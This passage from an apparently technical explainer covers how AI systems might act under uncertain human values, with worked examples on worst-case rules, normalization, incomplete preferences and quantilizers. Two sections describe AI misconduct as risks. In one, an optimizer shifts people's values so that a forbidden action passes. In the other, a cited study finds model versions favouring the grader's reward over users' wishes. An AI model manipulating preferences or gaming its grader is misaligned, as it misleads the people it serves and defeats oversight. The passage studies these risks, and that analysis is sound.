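Suppose the admissible value set contains two value functions, V and W. Option X scores 3 on V and 5 on W, while option Y scores 4 on V and 2 on W. The worst-case rule picks X, because its lowest score is 3 and Y's is 2.

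Multiplying W by 10 doesn't change how it ranks options and gambles, so the set still represents the same values. But X now scores 3 and 50, and Y scores 4 and 20, so the worst-case rule picks Y.

Averaging has a similar problem. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that an ethical theory measured in "micro-utils" would get far more influence than one measured in "utils".

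One response is to put all the functions on a common scale by equalizing a statistic such as their range or variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord examine such methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and show that rescaling separately for each decision leads to cycles. With only two options, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on every function, so adding up the scores amounts to counting votes. If three functions rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

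Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively recommend equalizing the variance across all the decisions someone might face, weighted by the probability of each. This avoids the cycles but requires a probability distribution over future decisions, which may be hard to provide for a general-purpose AI system.

Ecoffet and Lehman used a version of this method to train agents on simple moral dilemmas, measuring the variance over the situations the agent encounters. They also tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes and training a separate player to cast them. The players voted tactically, which could prevent the agent from choosing a good compromise that was no theory's favorite, and could leave a theory with no extra influence when it had more at stake.

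Another response is to measure every function in units of something that raises all of them, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva did in 2015 with certainty equivalents in money. For an AI system, the unit could be an hour of a nurse's time. If an hour is worth 1 point on both V and W, then X is worth 3 hours on V and 5 on W. Multiplying W by 10 doesn't change those numbers.

The choice of unit can still determine the answer. Suppose an hour of a teacher's time is worth 1 point on V but only 0.2 on W. X is then worth 3 teacher hours on V and 25 on W, while Y is worth 4 and 10, so the rule picks Y. With nurse hours as the unit, it picks X.

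Acting only when every function agrees, as in the road example, avoids this problem, because multiplying a function by 10 doesn't change which option it ranks higher. But V ranks Y above X and W ranks X above Y, so this approach gives no answer here.

### Values with no correct answer

A parcel has a weight even if nobody knows it. But the people the system serves may have no settled view on how to trade V against W, in which case there is no correct function to discover.

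Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2010) show in *Objective and subjective rationality in a multiple prior model* that the same set of probability distributions can support two different rules. The first ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set, which leaves many pairs unranked. The second compares options by their worst cases, which ranks every pair. For sets of values, the analogue of the first rule suits people whose values are incomplete. The worst-case rule always produces a choice, but that choice may imply a firmer preference than anyone has.

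Forcing people to choose can hide the difference. Suppose a person cares about both V and W and, for each choice, uses a weight on V that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. That person picks X half the time, when the weight is below 0.75. Benavoli and colleagues show that such a person looks irrational to a robot, despite choosing consistently whenever V and W agree. For this reason, they criticize the usual way of training language models on human preferences, which makes people pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable.

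Improving one option slightly can help show why someone's choices vary. Suppose X's scores rise to 3.1 and 5.1. Someone who thought X and Y exactly equal would now always choose X, but the person whose weighting of V and W shifts would still choose Y about 42% of the time. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, so the designers should also check whether the answers are steadier when V and W agree.

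If the robot acts only when one option is better on both functions, it can't choose between X and Y and does nothing. Incomplete values don't justify this inaction, because when neither option is better, either may be acceptable. The robot could instead rule out only options that are worse than some alternative on every function. With r = 0.3, the road change would then be acceptable.

The opposite change would also be allowed, because it has a positive value under some weightings. Allowing both can lead to a bad result over several decisions. The system could swap X for Y and later swap Y for an option that scores 2.9 and 4.9. Each swap is acceptable by itself, but the result is worse than X on both functions. To prevent this, the system could remember the options it has passed up and refuse any option that scores lower than one of them on every function.

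### When the system can move the set

A cautious dispatcher doesn't make the parcels lighter, but an AI system can change what people care about. Suppose r is 0.3, so the box set forbids the road change. If the system first persuades people to care a quarter less about each of the 40 harmed concerns, the worst-case value becomes

60 × 0.7 − 40 × 0.75 × 1.3 = 3,

and the set allows the change. An optimizer that gets a higher score for allowed changes has a reason to do this.

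The designers could require every action to pass under the values people held before the system influenced them. In the example, the worst-case value would still be −10. But people also change their minds for good reasons, such as discovering that a new road layout is quieter than they expected, and a system tied to their old values would ignore such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs, and on setting their short-term wants against their longer-term values. Somebody still has to choose those limits, ideally before the system can influence the choice.

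The system may also aim to satisfy whatever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions increasingly favored what they believed the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. A larger set of value functions won't protect against this if the system is trying to satisfy the grader that applies them.

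### Plotting cost against size

Designers can calculate, without knowing the true values, which actions become unavailable as the set grows. In the road example, the table shows that a box set with r = 0.5 requires an action to help three-quarters of the concerns. The designers can then ask whether they believe the errors could be that large and all in the same direction. The calculation requires a parameter that orders the sets from small to large, and designers also need a common scale if they want to say how much a lost action would have been worth.

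Analysts don't have to report a single size for an uncertainty set. Kurtz and van Parys note that NASA encourages engineers to report a whole curve of risk levels. *Friend or Foe* (2025) does something similar for a person who delegates to an AI system without knowing whether it is aligned. It traces the best available combinations of worst-case and best-case payoff, so the person can see how much potential benefit they would give up for each increase in protection.

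### Matching protection to the action

An action needs protection only against errors in the weights of the concerns it affects, and applying this rule requires no probabilities. If a change helps four concerns, harms one and doesn't affect the other 95, the limit on r under the box set is 3/5, or 0.60, however uncertain the weights of those 95 are.

Adding a margin to the weights assumes that the system knows everything the action affects. The designer in Lavaland forgot about lava, and no margin on the weights for dirt and grass would have corrected that. Wang and Dobriban's penalty for outcomes outside the set could cover an overlooked concern, but only if the designers can put a limit on the harm.

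### Reversible steps and capped losses

Suppose r is 0.3 and the city tries the change on a tenth of its roads first. The trial could lose at most 1 unit instead of 10. The worst-case rule still rejects it, because −1 is less than zero. Making a step smaller or easier to undo doesn't help the system act unless the designers also accept some possible loss.

With a permitted loss of 1 unit, the city can run the trial and extend the change if it goes well, for a possible gain of 50. This assumes that the city can undo the trial, that people's reactions are evidence of what they value, and that the trial doesn't just get them used to the result. It also requires a common scale that defines a loss of 1 unit.

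Light robustness caps the loss differently, by limiting how far the estimated value can fall below the best available. That makes sense if the estimate is roughly right, but with the railway value function that scores the crash at 1, a plan within 5% of the best would still be a crash.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the system optimizes. A *quantilizer* picks at random from a chosen top fraction of the available actions. If there are 1,000 actions and the estimate wrongly ranks a disastrous one first, an ordinary optimizer always picks it, but a quantilizer that uses the top 10% picks it only 1% of the time. The method relies on disasters being rare among the top-ranked actions. In the railway example, a quantilizer that used the top half would pick at random between the best setting and the crash, so it would crash the trains half the time.

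### Asking about the decision

Elicitation methods choose questions that shrink the set as much as possible. For a single decision, the designers may need to rule out far less of the set. With r = 0.3, the worst-case value of the road change is 10 units too low. Confirming that one weight is exactly 1 raises the worst case by 0.3, so the designers would need 34 such answers. If people can hold that many concerns in mind, a single question about whether the 60 gains together outweigh the 40 losses could be enough to decide.

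Asking a question is more useful when the errors are shared. If all the uncertainty comes from whether the survey favored drivers, finding that out resolves all 100 weights. If the 100 errors were independent, learning one of them would barely reduce the overall uncertainty.

All this assumes that an answer exists, that people would give the same answer later, and that the system hasn't steered them toward it. If the answers keep changing because people's values are incomplete, asking more questions won't shrink the set, and the designers must decide what the system may do while those values remain unsettled.
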